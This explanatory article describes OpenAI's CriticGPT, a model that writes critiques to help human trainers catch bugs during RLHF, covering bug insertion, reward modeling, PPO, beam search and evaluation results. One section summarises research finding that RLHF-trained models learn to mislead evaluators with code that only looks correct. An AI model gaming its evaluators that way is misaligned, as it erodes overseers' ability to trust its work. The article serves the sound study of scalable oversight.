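# CriticGPT and model-written critiques in human labeling

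## What problem were critique models for human labelers meant to solve?

CriticGPT is a language model that OpenAI built to review code. Given a programming question and ChatGPT's answer, it writes a critique that quotes parts of the answer and explains what is wrong with each. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* introduced the model on June 27, 2024, and *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) reported the experiments behind it. OpenAI meant the critiques for its trainers, the people it pays to rate and compare model answers, and was beginning to build such models into their work.

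### How a missed bug becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns people's opinions about answers into a score that a training algorithm can increase. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally optimize the first model against the reward model. OpenAI established this procedure in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

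In an invented example, a user asks for a Python function that tells whether a year is a leap year, and the model produces two answers. Answer A checks only whether the year is divisible by 4, and includes a clear explanation and a couple of worked examples. Answer B puts the full rule (divisible by 4, but not by 100 unless also by 400) in one dense line and explains nothing. A trainer tests both with 2023 and 2024, gets the right results from each, and picks A because it is easier to follow. The recorded choice, "A is better than B", is a preference label.

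The reward model is usually another language model, and its job is to predict choices like this one. It gives each answer a single score, r. In the common Bradley–Terry formulation, the predicted chance that a trainer prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that the trainer prefers A, and a one-point lead for A means about 73%. Because the trainer chose A, training raises A's score relative to B's. After training on enough labels, the reward model can score answers that no trainer has seen. In the last step, the original model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning changes the original model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

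But answer A wrongly counts 1900 and 2100 as leap years. The trainer never tried a century year, so the label favors the broken function. No later step corrects this, because the reward model learns from the label and the updated model learns from the reward model. One bad label among thousands hardly matters, but the effect is much larger if trainers keep missing the same sort of bug, such as one that appears only on unusual inputs. The reward model then learns to raise the score for a neat explanation without lowering it for a wrong result for 1900. Optimizing for that score yields code that passes a quick look but may not work.

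*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on this, published a few months after CriticGPT appeared. Ten students with Python experience judged programs written by a small coding model before and after RLHF. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The students' approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for programs written after RLHF, while the share of correct programs barely rose. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, the students accepted the faulty program 29.6% of the time before RLHF and 47.9% after. The post-RLHF programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, and some passed every test that a student wrote.

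For the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of code to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests, a stand-in for how their students checked code. In a parallel experiment on reading comprehension, they used reward models trained on real human judgments, and people again accepted wrong answers more often after RLHF (the rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with a reward model built from general chat preferences). When they rewarded correctness itself, the resulting models misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to come more from weak checking than from reinforcement learning itself.

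For some tasks, developers can do without a human trainer. A complete set of tests would have caught the leap-year bug, and Lambert describes RLHF as now one part of a longer process that also includes training on "verifiable rewards", where a program checks the answer. But much of what people ask of an assistant has no such tests, so a person has to judge the answer.

### Why pointing out a flaw might be enough

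*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that help people judge model output they could not judge reliably unaided. OpenAI argued that as ChatGPT improves, its remaining mistakes get subtler and the comparisons RLHF depends on get harder to make. McAleese and colleagues expected that even experienced experts would soon be unable to assess model output reliably, in which case hiring better trainers would only postpone the problem.

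Critiques help because checking a reported fault is easier than finding it. To find the fault in answer A, a trainer has to think of century years unprompted, but once somebody has written "try 1900", the trainer can check it in seconds. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, made the same point about bugs in code and compared it to the idea in complexity theory that checking a proposed solution can be easier than producing it. This difference also suggests how to train a model that writes critiques (a critic). If people can tell a good critique from a bad one, developers can train the critic with human feedback, then use it to help people with the harder job of judging the answers.

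A valid critique can show that an answer is bad, but an answer may still be bad when the critique finds nothing wrong. Trainers also have to check complaints that turn out to be false. A trainer who doesn't know the library the code uses may need as long to dismiss an imaginary bug as to review the code from scratch.

Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tested the idea on summaries. The task was to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, the narrator describes life under a king who turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. The model's summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned the game. The team trained its models to imitate human-written critiques, without reinforcement learning.

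In the main experiment, trainers had to write as many different criticisms of a summary as they could think of. Some worked alone. Others also saw eight model-written critiques, minus duplicates, and could adopt any of them with a click and edit them. The summaries were written by the model, by people doing the job honestly, or by people who deliberately planted a flaw that was hard to spot.

Trainers who were shown model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws. Because people may accept criticisms they are shown without checking them, some summaries contained planted flaws, whose writers knew exactly what was wrong. Trainers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without, each give or take 5 points. The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged the other criticisms, and accepted 71% as valid in the assisted group and 73% in the unassisted group. The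 extra criticisms were therefore about as sound as the ones people came up with alone, though the largest increase was in minor ones.

The result was promising, but the task was easy. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) acknowledges that a person needs only about ten minutes to evaluate such a summary. The experiment also didn't test the comparisons between answers that RLHF uses. Saunders and colleagues had first tried comparisons, but found them harder to work with and switched to counting flaws. Trainers who saw critiques rated the model's summaries lower (4.9 out of 7 on average, against 5.6), though the lower ratings weren't necessarily more accurate.

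Two months later, in August 2022, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* included the work in a company-wide plan. The plan was to train models with human feedback, train models to assist human evaluation, and eventually train models to do alignment research (research on making AI systems act as people intend). In explaining the second aim, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote that RLHF has a "fundamental limitation" because it assumes people can accurately evaluate what the models do. If people can't, models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear.

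Their main remedy was recursive reward modeling, in which developers use human feedback to train models that help people evaluate models on harder tasks. Their examples included the summary critiques (with the 50% figure), a model that summarized the chapters of a book, and a model that looked up sources on the web. They also announced a set of coding tasks chosen to be very hard for people to evaluate without assistance. Among the plan's limitations, they noted that AI assistance could amplify even subtle biases in the assistant. If every trainer consults the same critic, the flaws it misses can go unmarked in all of their labels.

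### The /safedir example

With CriticGPT, OpenAI extended the method from summaries to code that ChatGPT had written. OpenAI's announcement uses an example task from a 2022 study by Neil Perry and colleagues on whether AI assistants lead people to write insecure code. The task is to write a Python function that takes a file path and opens the file only if it is inside a directory called /safedir. ChatGPT's solution converts the path to an absolute one and uses Python's `startswith()` to check that it begins with the text "/safedir".

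At first glance, the function looks safe. The conversion step blocks a well-known attack that uses ".." in a path to reach files outside the permitted directory. A trainer who tested the obvious cases would see the function work correctly.

| Path requested | What the check does | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| /safedir/report.txt | lets it through | let it through |
| /etc/passwd | blocks it | block it |
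| /safedir/../etc/passwd | blocks it | block it |
| /safedir_old/keys.txt | lets it through | block it |
| /safedir/link, a symbolic link to /etc/passwd | lets it through | block it |

CriticGPT's critique quotes the line with the check and calls it insecure because users could exploit it with symbolic links or similarly named directories. Both criticisms are correct. `startswith()` compares characters without checking where the directory name ends, so /safedir_old passes as if it were inside /safedir. A symbolic link is a file that redirects to another location. A link inside /safedir passes the check because its own path begins with /safedir, and the function then opens whatever the link leads to, even if that is outside /safedir.

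The critique then recommends `os.path.commonpath` or a more robust method. `commonpath` compares paths one directory name at a time, which fixes the /safedir_old problem. It does not follow symbolic links, so the second vulnerability remains unless the programmer resolves the links first, for instance with `os.path.realpath`. Although the advice does not fully fix the code, the critique gives a trainer enough to decide whether the answer deserves a high rating, because it identifies one line to check and two attacks to try.

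OpenAI's post shows only this comment. McAleese and colleagues printed the fuller critique in an appendix, and its other comments are weaker. CriticGPT also objected that the function opens files only for reading, although the task didn't require writing to them, and warned about how the code prints error messages. The researchers noted that it overstated the severity of these issues. A trainer reading the whole critique would have to separate the serious complaint from the others.

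### Who built it, and why they chose code

The paper, dated June 28, 2024, describes the project as joint work of OpenAI's "superalignment scalable oversight team". Superalignment was the company's effort to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people. Leike, who co-led it with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, argued for working on code. The paper's authors were Nat McAleese, Rai (Michael) Pokorny, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, Evgenia Nitishinskaya, Maja Trębacz and Leike.

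Leike had left OpenAI by the time the paper came out, and a note on its first page marks his contribution as work done while he was there. He had announced his resignation in mid-May, right after Sutskever announced his own (Fortune, 2024). On May 17, six weeks before the CriticGPT announcement, Fortune relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and would fold it into its wider research. Schulman and Wu had also left by late August, according to Fortune, so all three people who wrote the 2022 plan were gone within about two months of CriticGPT's publication.

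McAleese and colleagues gave three reasons for choosing code. The first comes from the 2022 plan. If OpenAI intends to have models do alignment research, much of that research will be programming, and people will need to check it. The second is that people already use language models to write software, and buggy or insecure code can compromise real systems. The third is that code is "crisp", meaning it is easier to settle whether a reported bug is real and important than whether a reply in an open-ended conversation is good.

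Code is a convenient place to study critics, and probably a favorable one, because flaws in code can be easier to confirm than to find. In the /safedir case, a trainer can check whether the flaw is real by creating a directory called /safedir_old and running the function. No such test exists for a complaint that advice is unbalanced or an essay is unconvincing, so the gap in difficulty between finding a flaw and confirming it may well be narrower for those tasks.

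## How was CriticGPT trained, and how does it write a critique?

Critiques are supposed to help trainers find flaws they would miss on their own, but trainers face the same difficulty when they rate critiques. A trainer can quickly check a complaint about the /safedir function, but will notice that a critique left it out only if they already know about the flaw. OpenAI therefore had trainers put bugs into code themselves and then rate critiques of that code. The rest of the training follows the same RLHF steps as ChatGPT's, with critiques in place of answers. Once trained, CriticGPT also uses a search procedure each time it writes a critique.

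### Inserting a bug

Almost all of the code came from the questions and answers in OpenAI's RLHF pipeline. McAleese and colleagues selected answers in which at least half the lines were Python and kept only the largest block of code from each. A trainer then inserted a subtle bug into the code, a step the researchers call "tampering", and described the bug as if they had caught it in code review.

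Their example starts with a request for a function that makes a list of n lists. ChatGPT's version works:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]
```

The trainer changed the second line to `return [[]] * n`. Printing `n_lists(3)` shows `[[], [], []]` with either version, so that test doesn't expose the bug. The original builds three separate lists, while the edited version repeats a single list three times. After running `x = n_lists(3)` and `x[0].append(1)`, `x` is `[[1], [], []]` with the original and `[[1], [1], [1]]` with the edited version. The trainer explained in the bug description that the code creates several references to the same list, so a change to one shows up in all of them.

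Before submitting a bug, trainers were told to test it on a current critic and check that at least one of three critiques missed it. If the critic found the bug too easily, the trainer made a trickier one. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this rule, but McAleese and colleagues report that it made the bugs noticeably harder to find, both for critics and for the research team. The researchers updated the critic twice during data collection, so trainers designed many of the bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT.

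The rule mostly removes bugs that the critic nearly always finds. If the critic catches a certain bug in half of its critiques, the chance of at least one miss in three independent tries is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. Even a bug that the critic catches 80% of the time passes about half the time. Keeping such bugs probably suits the next step, because when some critiques catch a bug and others miss it, the trainer has a real difference to rate.

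The team also checked whether the edits left an obvious trace, such as unusual spacing, that a critic could learn to look for instead of the bug. They trained classifiers to tell edited code from unedited code. Small models struggled while larger ones did steadily better, which is roughly what one would expect if detecting the edits requires some understanding of the code.

### Rating the critiques

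Next, the trainer who had inserted the bug compared four critiques of the edited code. Models had written three of them, and the fourth was the trainer's own description of the bug, which the researchers call the "gold critique".

On the form, trainers rated from 1 to 7 whether each critique pointed out the inserted bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, whether it contained at least one nitpick or "fake problem" (a hallucinated bug), and how concise it was. They then gave an overall rating of how good each critique was relative to the others. Their instructions were to favor accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques without nitpicks. They explained their ratings in writing, and more experienced reviewers checked a random sample (a median of 14% of each trainer's tasks).

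In the n_lists example, one critique quotes `[[]] * n`, and another is a complaint that the function's name is not very descriptive. A trainer who has just planted the shared-list bug can tell immediately that the second critique misses it. The critic is given only the question and the code, so it doesn't know in advance what the bug is.

Trainers typically rated their own gold critiques higher than independent raters did, though they occasionally marked a model's critique as more helpful or more comprehensive. For the evaluations, McAleese and colleagues made sure that no one rated their own critiques.

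Code with one known bug can also contain others. In the printed example, ChatGPT's code includes a second function, `reverse_list`, which returns `input_list[:-1:]`. This drops the last item and keeps the rest in order, whereas `[::-1]` would reverse the list. McAleese and colleagues don't comment on it, and it may be a slip in preparing the figure. But a trainer judging whether a critique had missed any severe problem would have had to find this one without help.

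### Why trainers needed to know the bug

McAleese and colleagues saw several problems with the simpler approach of having trainers rate critiques of unmodified ChatGPT code. Many answers contain no severe bug, which makes critiques of them less useful for training. When there is a bug, trainers may not notice that a critique missed it, and they may be unable to check an obscure claim. Style also affects which critique trainers prefer, so a high preference rate can exaggerate how good a critic is at finding bugs.

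The researchers tested how consistent the ratings were by having two trainers judge the same pair of critiques. The trainers often disagreed about which critique was better when the code was ChatGPT output that an earlier trainer had rated poorly and they had no reference bug. They agreed significantly more often on code with an inserted bug and a description of it. Of the individual questions, they agreed most on whether a critique mentioned the inserted bug, and less on others, such as whether it contained nitpicks.

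McAleese and colleagues show these results as bar charts without printing the percentages. For a rough sense of scale, the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), reported that trainers agreed with each other about 73% of the time when comparing ordinary answers. In the CriticGPT comparison, the inserted-bug tasks had both a description and a different kind of bug, so some of the extra agreement may come from the bugs themselves rather than from the description.

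The researchers collected data over several months, across many versions and sizes of model. They report the size of the combined dataset only in tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Dividing each total by the average length of an example gives an estimate of the number of examples.

| | Code with inserted bugs | Unmodified code |
|---|---|---|
| Examples (estimated) | 7,300 | 5,700 |
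| Model-written critiques per example (estimated) | 3 | 4 |
| Average answer length, in tokens | 396 | 313 |
| Average model-written critique, in tokens | 310 | 226 |
| Average human-written critique, in tokens | 126 | none |

By this estimate, about 56% of the examples had inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues write that the "large majority" of their training data came from tampering, which is hard to reconcile with that figure, and they don't explain the difference.

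The researchers also trained critics only on comparisons from unmodified code. These critics did much worse on both inserted bugs and detected bugs, which are errors that ChatGPT had made and an earlier trainer had caught. The result on detected bugs is more informative, because critics that had never been trained on inserted bugs might be expected to do badly on them. The researchers suspected that disagreement among trainers had produced a worse reward model.

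Still, this is fairly weak evidence for how much the inserted bugs helped. McAleese and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of the human raters, and they published neither the scores nor a human evaluation. Removing the inserted-bug examples also removes more than half of the dataset, by the estimate above. The researchers don't mention replacing them, so part of the drop may have come from having less data.

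Inserted bugs have a drawback too, because they differ from the mistakes ChatGPT makes naturally. McAleese and colleagues found that reinforcement learning taught the critic to omit many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. They suggested training models to insert the bugs instead, which they hoped would produce code closer to what an assistant normally writes.

A later experiment, *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), automated bug insertion with simple rules. A program took correct solutions and changed each in one place, for example by swapping a comparison operator or shifting a range by one. The researchers kept 7,358 altered versions that failed at least one test. This method produces bugs that are certain to be real with little effort, but one-place edits probably resemble a model's natural mistakes even less than the bugs that trainers carefully insert.

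### Training the reward model

CriticGPT, ChatGPT and their reward models all started from the same GPT-4-family checkpoint, so a stronger starting model can't explain CriticGPT's better results. CriticGPT's fine-tuning also used less compute than ChatGPT's. For a closer comparison, McAleese and colleagues trained another version of ChatGPT on a subset of its usual data, with a training run similar in length to CriticGPT's.

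CriticGPT's reward model learned from all of the critique comparisons and as much ChatGPT preference data as the compute budget allowed. It was trained to predict the overall ranking, so mentioning the inserted bug increased a critique's reward only to the extent that trainers took it into account in their overall ratings.

Ranking four critiques gives six pairs, since each critique can be compared with three others. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model to reduce this loss, averaged over all pairs from the same prompt:

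loss = −log P(preferred over other)

P is the Bradley–Terry probability, calculated from the two scores as before. If the reward model gives the preferred critique 1.2 and the other 0.2, the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is about 1.31, so training raises the preferred critique's score relative to the other's. McAleese and colleagues don't give their loss function, but they describe their pipeline as similar to ChatGPT's, so they probably used something close to this.

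### Training the critic with PPO

The next step was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced for tasks such as simulated robotics and Atari games. In this setting, the critic writes a critique of some code and the reward model scores it. A second network, the value function, estimates what score to expect. The difference between the actual and expected results is the advantage. Suppose the value function predicts 0.5 and the critique scores 1.1. The advantage is 0.6, and PPO makes the choices that led to this critique more likely. If the critique had scored below 0.5, PPO would make them less likely. (In practice, the algorithm calculates advantages token by token.)

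PPO limits how much it changes the model in response to one batch of critiques. Let ρ be the probability that the updated critic gives to a token, divided by the probability it had when the critic wrote the critique. With advantage A, PPO tries to increase:

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token had a 10% probability. If its advantage is positive, raising the probability improves the objective until it reaches 12%, and if its advantage is negative, lowering the probability improves the objective until it reaches 8%. Because PPO takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, a change in the wrong direction still counts in full.

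Without a limit, repeated updates on the same batch can change the model so much that it performs worse. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that random behavior got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2, and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty.

Many small updates can still add up to a large change, and the model may end up exploiting the reward model's mistakes, as in the leap-year example. InstructGPT's training therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model's starting point:

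adjusted reward = r − β × log(new probability / starting probability)

The probabilities are for the whole answer. If β is 0.1 and the trained model is 20 times as likely as the starting model to write a given answer, the penalty is about 0.3. This discourages large changes in the text that bring only small gains in reward.

McAleese and colleagues used methods similar to ChatGPT's but published none of their PPO settings, such as the clipping range or the strength of any penalty. They do specify that, at this stage, they trained the critic only on critique requests from the reward model's dataset.

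Saunders and colleagues had trained their earlier critics to imitate human-written critiques. A later experiment in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what reinforcement learning can add. The critic commented on a program, a second model revised the program, and the critic earned a reward if the revision passed a set of tests. On a benchmark of difficult programming contest problems, the second model solved 7.88% without critiques and 8.36% with critiques from either the untrained model or a critic trained only by imitation. With critiques from the critic trained by reinforcement learning, it solved 11.76%.

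Xie and colleagues found PPO unstable for this purpose because the value function gave noisy estimates. They switched to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does not use a value function, as Lambert explains. The critic writes several critiques of the same program, and GRPO compares each critique's reward with the group's average. *Critique-Coder* (2025) describes another reward that needs no human ratings, based on whether the model's critique reaches the correct verdict.

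Rewards like these avoid disagreement between trainers, but they require a reliable way to tell whether code is correct. McAleese and colleagues wanted a method that could extend to open-ended tasks with no such check. Human ratings also reflect whether a critique is useful to a person. A critique that helps another model fix a program may still be hard for a trainer to follow.

### Searching for a better critique

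After PPO, the critic can write a critique in one go, but these critiques tend to be short. McAleese and colleagues developed Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS) to get longer critiques without simply accepting more false claims. Beam search extends several partial drafts at once and keeps the most promising. FSBS does this with critiques, using the reward model to choose among them.

It relies on the critic's format, in which each comment follows a quoted piece of code, or highlight. Three backticks mark the start of a highlight. If the software adds those backticks to the end of a draft, the critic has to continue by quoting some code and commenting on it. The search then works as follows:

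1. The software starts a critique with the opening backticks, and the critic writes four different continuations (n = 4).
2. The reward model scores all four, and the software keeps the best two (k = 2).
3. The software removes the marker that ends each of these critiques, along with the last paragraph if it contains no highlight. It adds new opening backticks, and the critic writes four continuations of each.
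4. The software repeats the scoring, selection and continuation until it has done four rounds in total (d = 4).
5. It chooses one critique from all those written in any round.

Removing the last paragraph makes sense because critiques often end with a general remark, and another comment would read oddly after it. For example, CriticGPT's full critique of the /safedir code ends with a statement that the issues must be addressed.

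The first round produces 4 critiques. Each of the next three rounds extends 2 critiques in 4 ways, producing 8. The total is 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28, which McAleese and colleagues express as n × [k × (d − 1) + 1], with n = 4, k = 2 and d = 4. The final critique can come from any round, so the search can return a short one if the additions made it worse.

To choose among the 28, the software looks for the highest value of:

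rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER × num_highlights

Here, rm_score is the reward model's score, num_highlights is the number of quoted passages, and LENGTH_MODIFIER is a number the developers set. Suppose critique A scores 1.0 and has 2 highlights, while critique B scores 0.4 and has 5.

| LENGTH_MODIFIER | Critique A | Critique B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 | A |
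| 0.3 | 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6 | 0.4 + 1.5 = 1.9 | B |

The two are tied at 0.2. A higher setting favors critiques that cover more possible problems, but these also contain more nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. Developers can change the setting without retraining the critic.

Because the software forces a highlight at the start, all 28 critiques comment on at least one piece of code, even if the code has no flaws. Saunders and colleagues also made their model write a critique whether or not the answer was flawed, but it could separately estimate whether there was a flaw, so they could decide when to ask for a critique. McAleese and colleagues describe no such check in FSBS.

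The researchers tried four settings of LENGTH_MODIFIER, which gave averages of about two, three, four and five highlights per critique. They also ran the search with ChatGPT writing the critiques and CriticGPT's reward model scoring them. This improved ChatGPT's critiques, but CriticGPT still offered a better range of trade-offs between coverage and false claims.

McAleese and colleagues use "CriticGPT" to mean the critic trained with reinforcement learning and run with FSBS, at the setting that averages four highlights, unless they note otherwise. They call the same critic without FSBS "CriticGPT (RL only)". They used that version in the comparison with the less-trained ChatGPT, and to look for problems in ChatGPT training data that trainers had rated "flawless". For a separate test on competition programming, they used an early critic, also without FSBS.

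## Does the critic find more bugs than the trainers do?

To test CriticGPT on its own, McAleese and colleagues had trainers do the same job of reading a question and ChatGPT's code and writing a critique. The trainers came from the pool that labels data for ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. They could run the code and consult reference manuals, while CriticGPT had only the text of the question and the code. They could decline a task but did so only 4% of the time, usually because the task was broken or not in English.

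Comparing the critic with the trainers is the right test for a labeling tool, since the tool would affect the trainers' labels. It is weaker evidence of how the critic compares with professional code reviewers. McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely outperform the models.

They also leave out how many trainers took part. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a later reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developers should report how many people were in a human baseline, their qualifications, and how they were recruited. The number matters here because a few trainers could have written most of the human critiques, and the results would then depend heavily on those individuals.

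### Bugs that trainers inserted

The researchers first tested on code with inserted bugs that they had kept out of the training data. CriticGPT caught the most bugs, followed by ordinary ChatGPT, and the trainers caught far fewer than either. The chart of these results has no exact values, but another chart comparing several versions of the models has an axis marked at 70% and 80%, so the models probably caught roughly that share of the inserted bugs.

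CriticGPT had an advantage on this test because it had trained on the same kind of bugs. That training can't explain the whole gap between CriticGPT and the trainers, because ChatGPT didn't have it and still caught many more bugs than the trainers did. The selection of bugs also put the models at a disadvantage, because trainers were supposed to replace any bug that a critic always found, while nobody removed bugs that were easy for people to find.

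McAleese and colleagues read some of the human critiques to see why trainers did worse, and gave three reasons, starting with the most important:

1. Trainers wrote shorter reviews, with fewer comments.
2. They sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular Python library.
3. Some of the inserted bugs were simply hard to spot.

Part of CriticGPT's lead over the trainers may come from listing more suspected problems. The researchers found throughout the project that a critique with more claims is more likely to include the bug, and CriticGPT's search procedure pushes it to make more claims. Trainers told to write down every possible problem might have closed some of the gap, but the researchers don't report trying this.

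Other trainers from the same pool also rated the critiques. They saw four at once, without knowing who or what had written each, and had a description of the bug to refer to. On inserted bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

McAleese and colleagues summarize such results as Elo scores, a system best known from chess. If critics A and B have scores R(A) and R(B), the estimated chance that a rater prefers A's critique is

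P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

This is the reward model's Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. A lead of 200 points gives a win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76%. A win rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(4), or about 241 points.

A win means only that one critique got a higher rating than the other, and a tie counts as half a win. A critique rated 2 out of 7 beats one rated 1 out of 7, even though both are poor. The 80% figure is therefore not the share of bugs that CriticGPT caught.

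### Bugs that ChatGPT made itself

The second test used detected bugs, which came from cases where a trainer had given ChatGPT's code a low score and pointed out a clear problem. These bugs are closer to what trainers see in their daily work, but they are easier. Human critiques were comprehensive more often on detected bugs than on inserted ones, and raters judged the inserted bugs to be more severe.

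CriticGPT's lead was much smaller here. McAleese and colleagues report 69% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% intervals. The table gives approximate 95% intervals calculated from theirs, along with the Elo lead equivalent to each win rate.

| Comparison on detected bugs | Win rate | Approximate 95% interval | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against trainers | 62.8% | 58% to 67% | 91 |
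| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 57% to 69% | 90 |

CriticGPT's win rates against people and against ChatGPT both round to 63%, which has caused some confusion. The paper's abstract uses the figure for the comparison with people. OpenAI's announcement uses it for the comparison with ChatGPT, and attributes the preference partly to CriticGPT producing fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s CriticGPT uses generative AI to spot errors in generative AI’s outputs* (2024) applied that explanation to the comparison with people, where it doesn't fit because the human critiques contained far fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than CriticGPT's did.

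CriticGPT beat ordinary ChatGPT and the trainers by the same margin on detected bugs, which also suggests that ChatGPT and the trainers were about level with each other. This assumes that Elo leads can be subtracted from one another, which is only roughly true of human preferences. On inserted bugs, raters clearly preferred ChatGPT's critiques to the human ones. So whether even an ordinary model reviews code better than a trainer depends a good deal on which bugs are in the test.

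The closest measure of bug detection is whether a critique was comprehensive, since a preferred critique doesn't necessarily catch more bugs. CriticGPT did better on this than either ChatGPT or the trainers, though the chart again gives no values. The chart comparing model versions has a scale from 45% to 70% for this measure, so even the best version seems to have missed a clear and severe problem in roughly three out of ten critiques.

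A more basic limitation is that the set of detected bugs includes only those a trainer had already noticed. OpenAI wanted a critic to find the bugs that trainers miss, and this test contains none of them.

A later benchmark gives some idea of how much this matters. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 proposed code changes from open-source projects, each with a bug that developers later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the projects accepted the changes and missed the other half, which were reported later. Counting only its top five comments, the best AI reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed.

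The AI reviewer's score on bugs that people had already caught therefore overstated its ability, although it still found most of the bugs they had missed. The overall comparison, 71.9% for the AI and 50% for people, is less informative because the researchers chose equal numbers of caught and missed bugs, so the human score had to be 50%. The 82.1% they report for people and AI combined also depends on that choice. It counts all the bugs people caught and the 64.2% of missed bugs that the AI found, and doesn't come from observing people and AI work together.

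Inserted bugs don't depend on a trainer having noticed them, but they can fill the gap only if they resemble the bugs that people miss. Later work suggests that artificial bugs can be too easy. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), twelve models reviewed hardware designs that contained either a real mistake by a code-writing model or a one-operator change made for testing. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 artificial ones (1.8%). *BugPilot* (2025) reports that coding agents also had more trouble with bugs that other agents had introduced by accident than with existing artificial ones.

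In OpenAI's data the order was reversed, at least for people, who had more trouble finding the inserted bugs than the natural ones. The results don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI's trainers were trying to fool a critic, which takes more thought than swapping an operator, and someone had already caught each of the natural bugs used for comparison.

Natural bugs can be very hard to find when researchers select them differently. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) used model-written Python functions that passed the tests the model could see but failed hidden ones. A single reading by an AI reviewer from another company flagged 10.7% of the 110 faulty functions. Eight readings together flagged 30.0%, but also 16.0% of the correct functions. Some of the misses may not be the reviewer's fault. The first three groups of reviewers all missed 57 of the faulty functions,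 and two AI raters judged that in 44 of these the instructions didn't specify what the hidden tests required.

Dong's last figure is for correct functions, but both sets in OpenAI's main tests contain only code with a known bug, so they can't measure how often the critic would object to correct code. In Mahmud's full benchmark, which had equal numbers of correct and faulty designs, the twelve models rejected correct designs 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. Mahmud tested different models on a different task, but a trainer would want the same two numbers for CriticGPT.

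### How much the training added

A larger model would also catch more bugs, so McAleese and colleagues estimated how much larger ChatGPT would have to be to match CriticGPT. They trained versions of both at a range of sizes, the smallest with about one ten-thousandth of the compute used in GPT-4's pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns to predict text. ChatGPT missed fewer inserted bugs as it got larger. Extending this trend beyond GPT-4's size, the researchers estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times the pre-training compute to match the miss rate of CriticGPT (RL only), the version without the search procedure.

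That is a large gain from a dataset of roughly 13,000 examples. But the researchers call the estimate naive because it assumes the trend continues well past their largest model. It also applies only to inserted bugs, the kind CriticGPT had mostly trained on.

On detected bugs, the same version of CriticGPT could be less comprehensive than the production version of ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning, which had made the critic more cautious about what it reported, and to ChatGPT having received more training. CriticGPT (RL only) was better than a ChatGPT with a similar amount of training at covering the real problems and avoiding false or trivial ones. So the critique data helped on natural bugs, but there is no reason to think the factor of 30 applies to them.

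Another experiment compared critics with the classifiers that detect edited code. Saunders and colleagues had earlier asked whether a model that can tell an answer is poor can also point out the flaw to a person. If it can't, its critiques leave out flaws the model can detect. To see how much the critics were leaving out, McAleese and colleagues used a lot of extra good and bad code to make the classifiers as accurate as they could.

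Critics caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time even in the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. The classifier therefore couldn't serve as an upper limit on what a critic might find. One possible reason, which the researchers don't test, is that a critic works through the code in writing, whereas the classifier gives only a score.

The 54% is probably lower than the critics' usual rate on inserted bugs, so the code that fooled the classifier seems to have been somewhat harder for critics too. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a classifier isn't enough to bring out what a model knows, and they left the original question open.

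### The answers rated "flawless"

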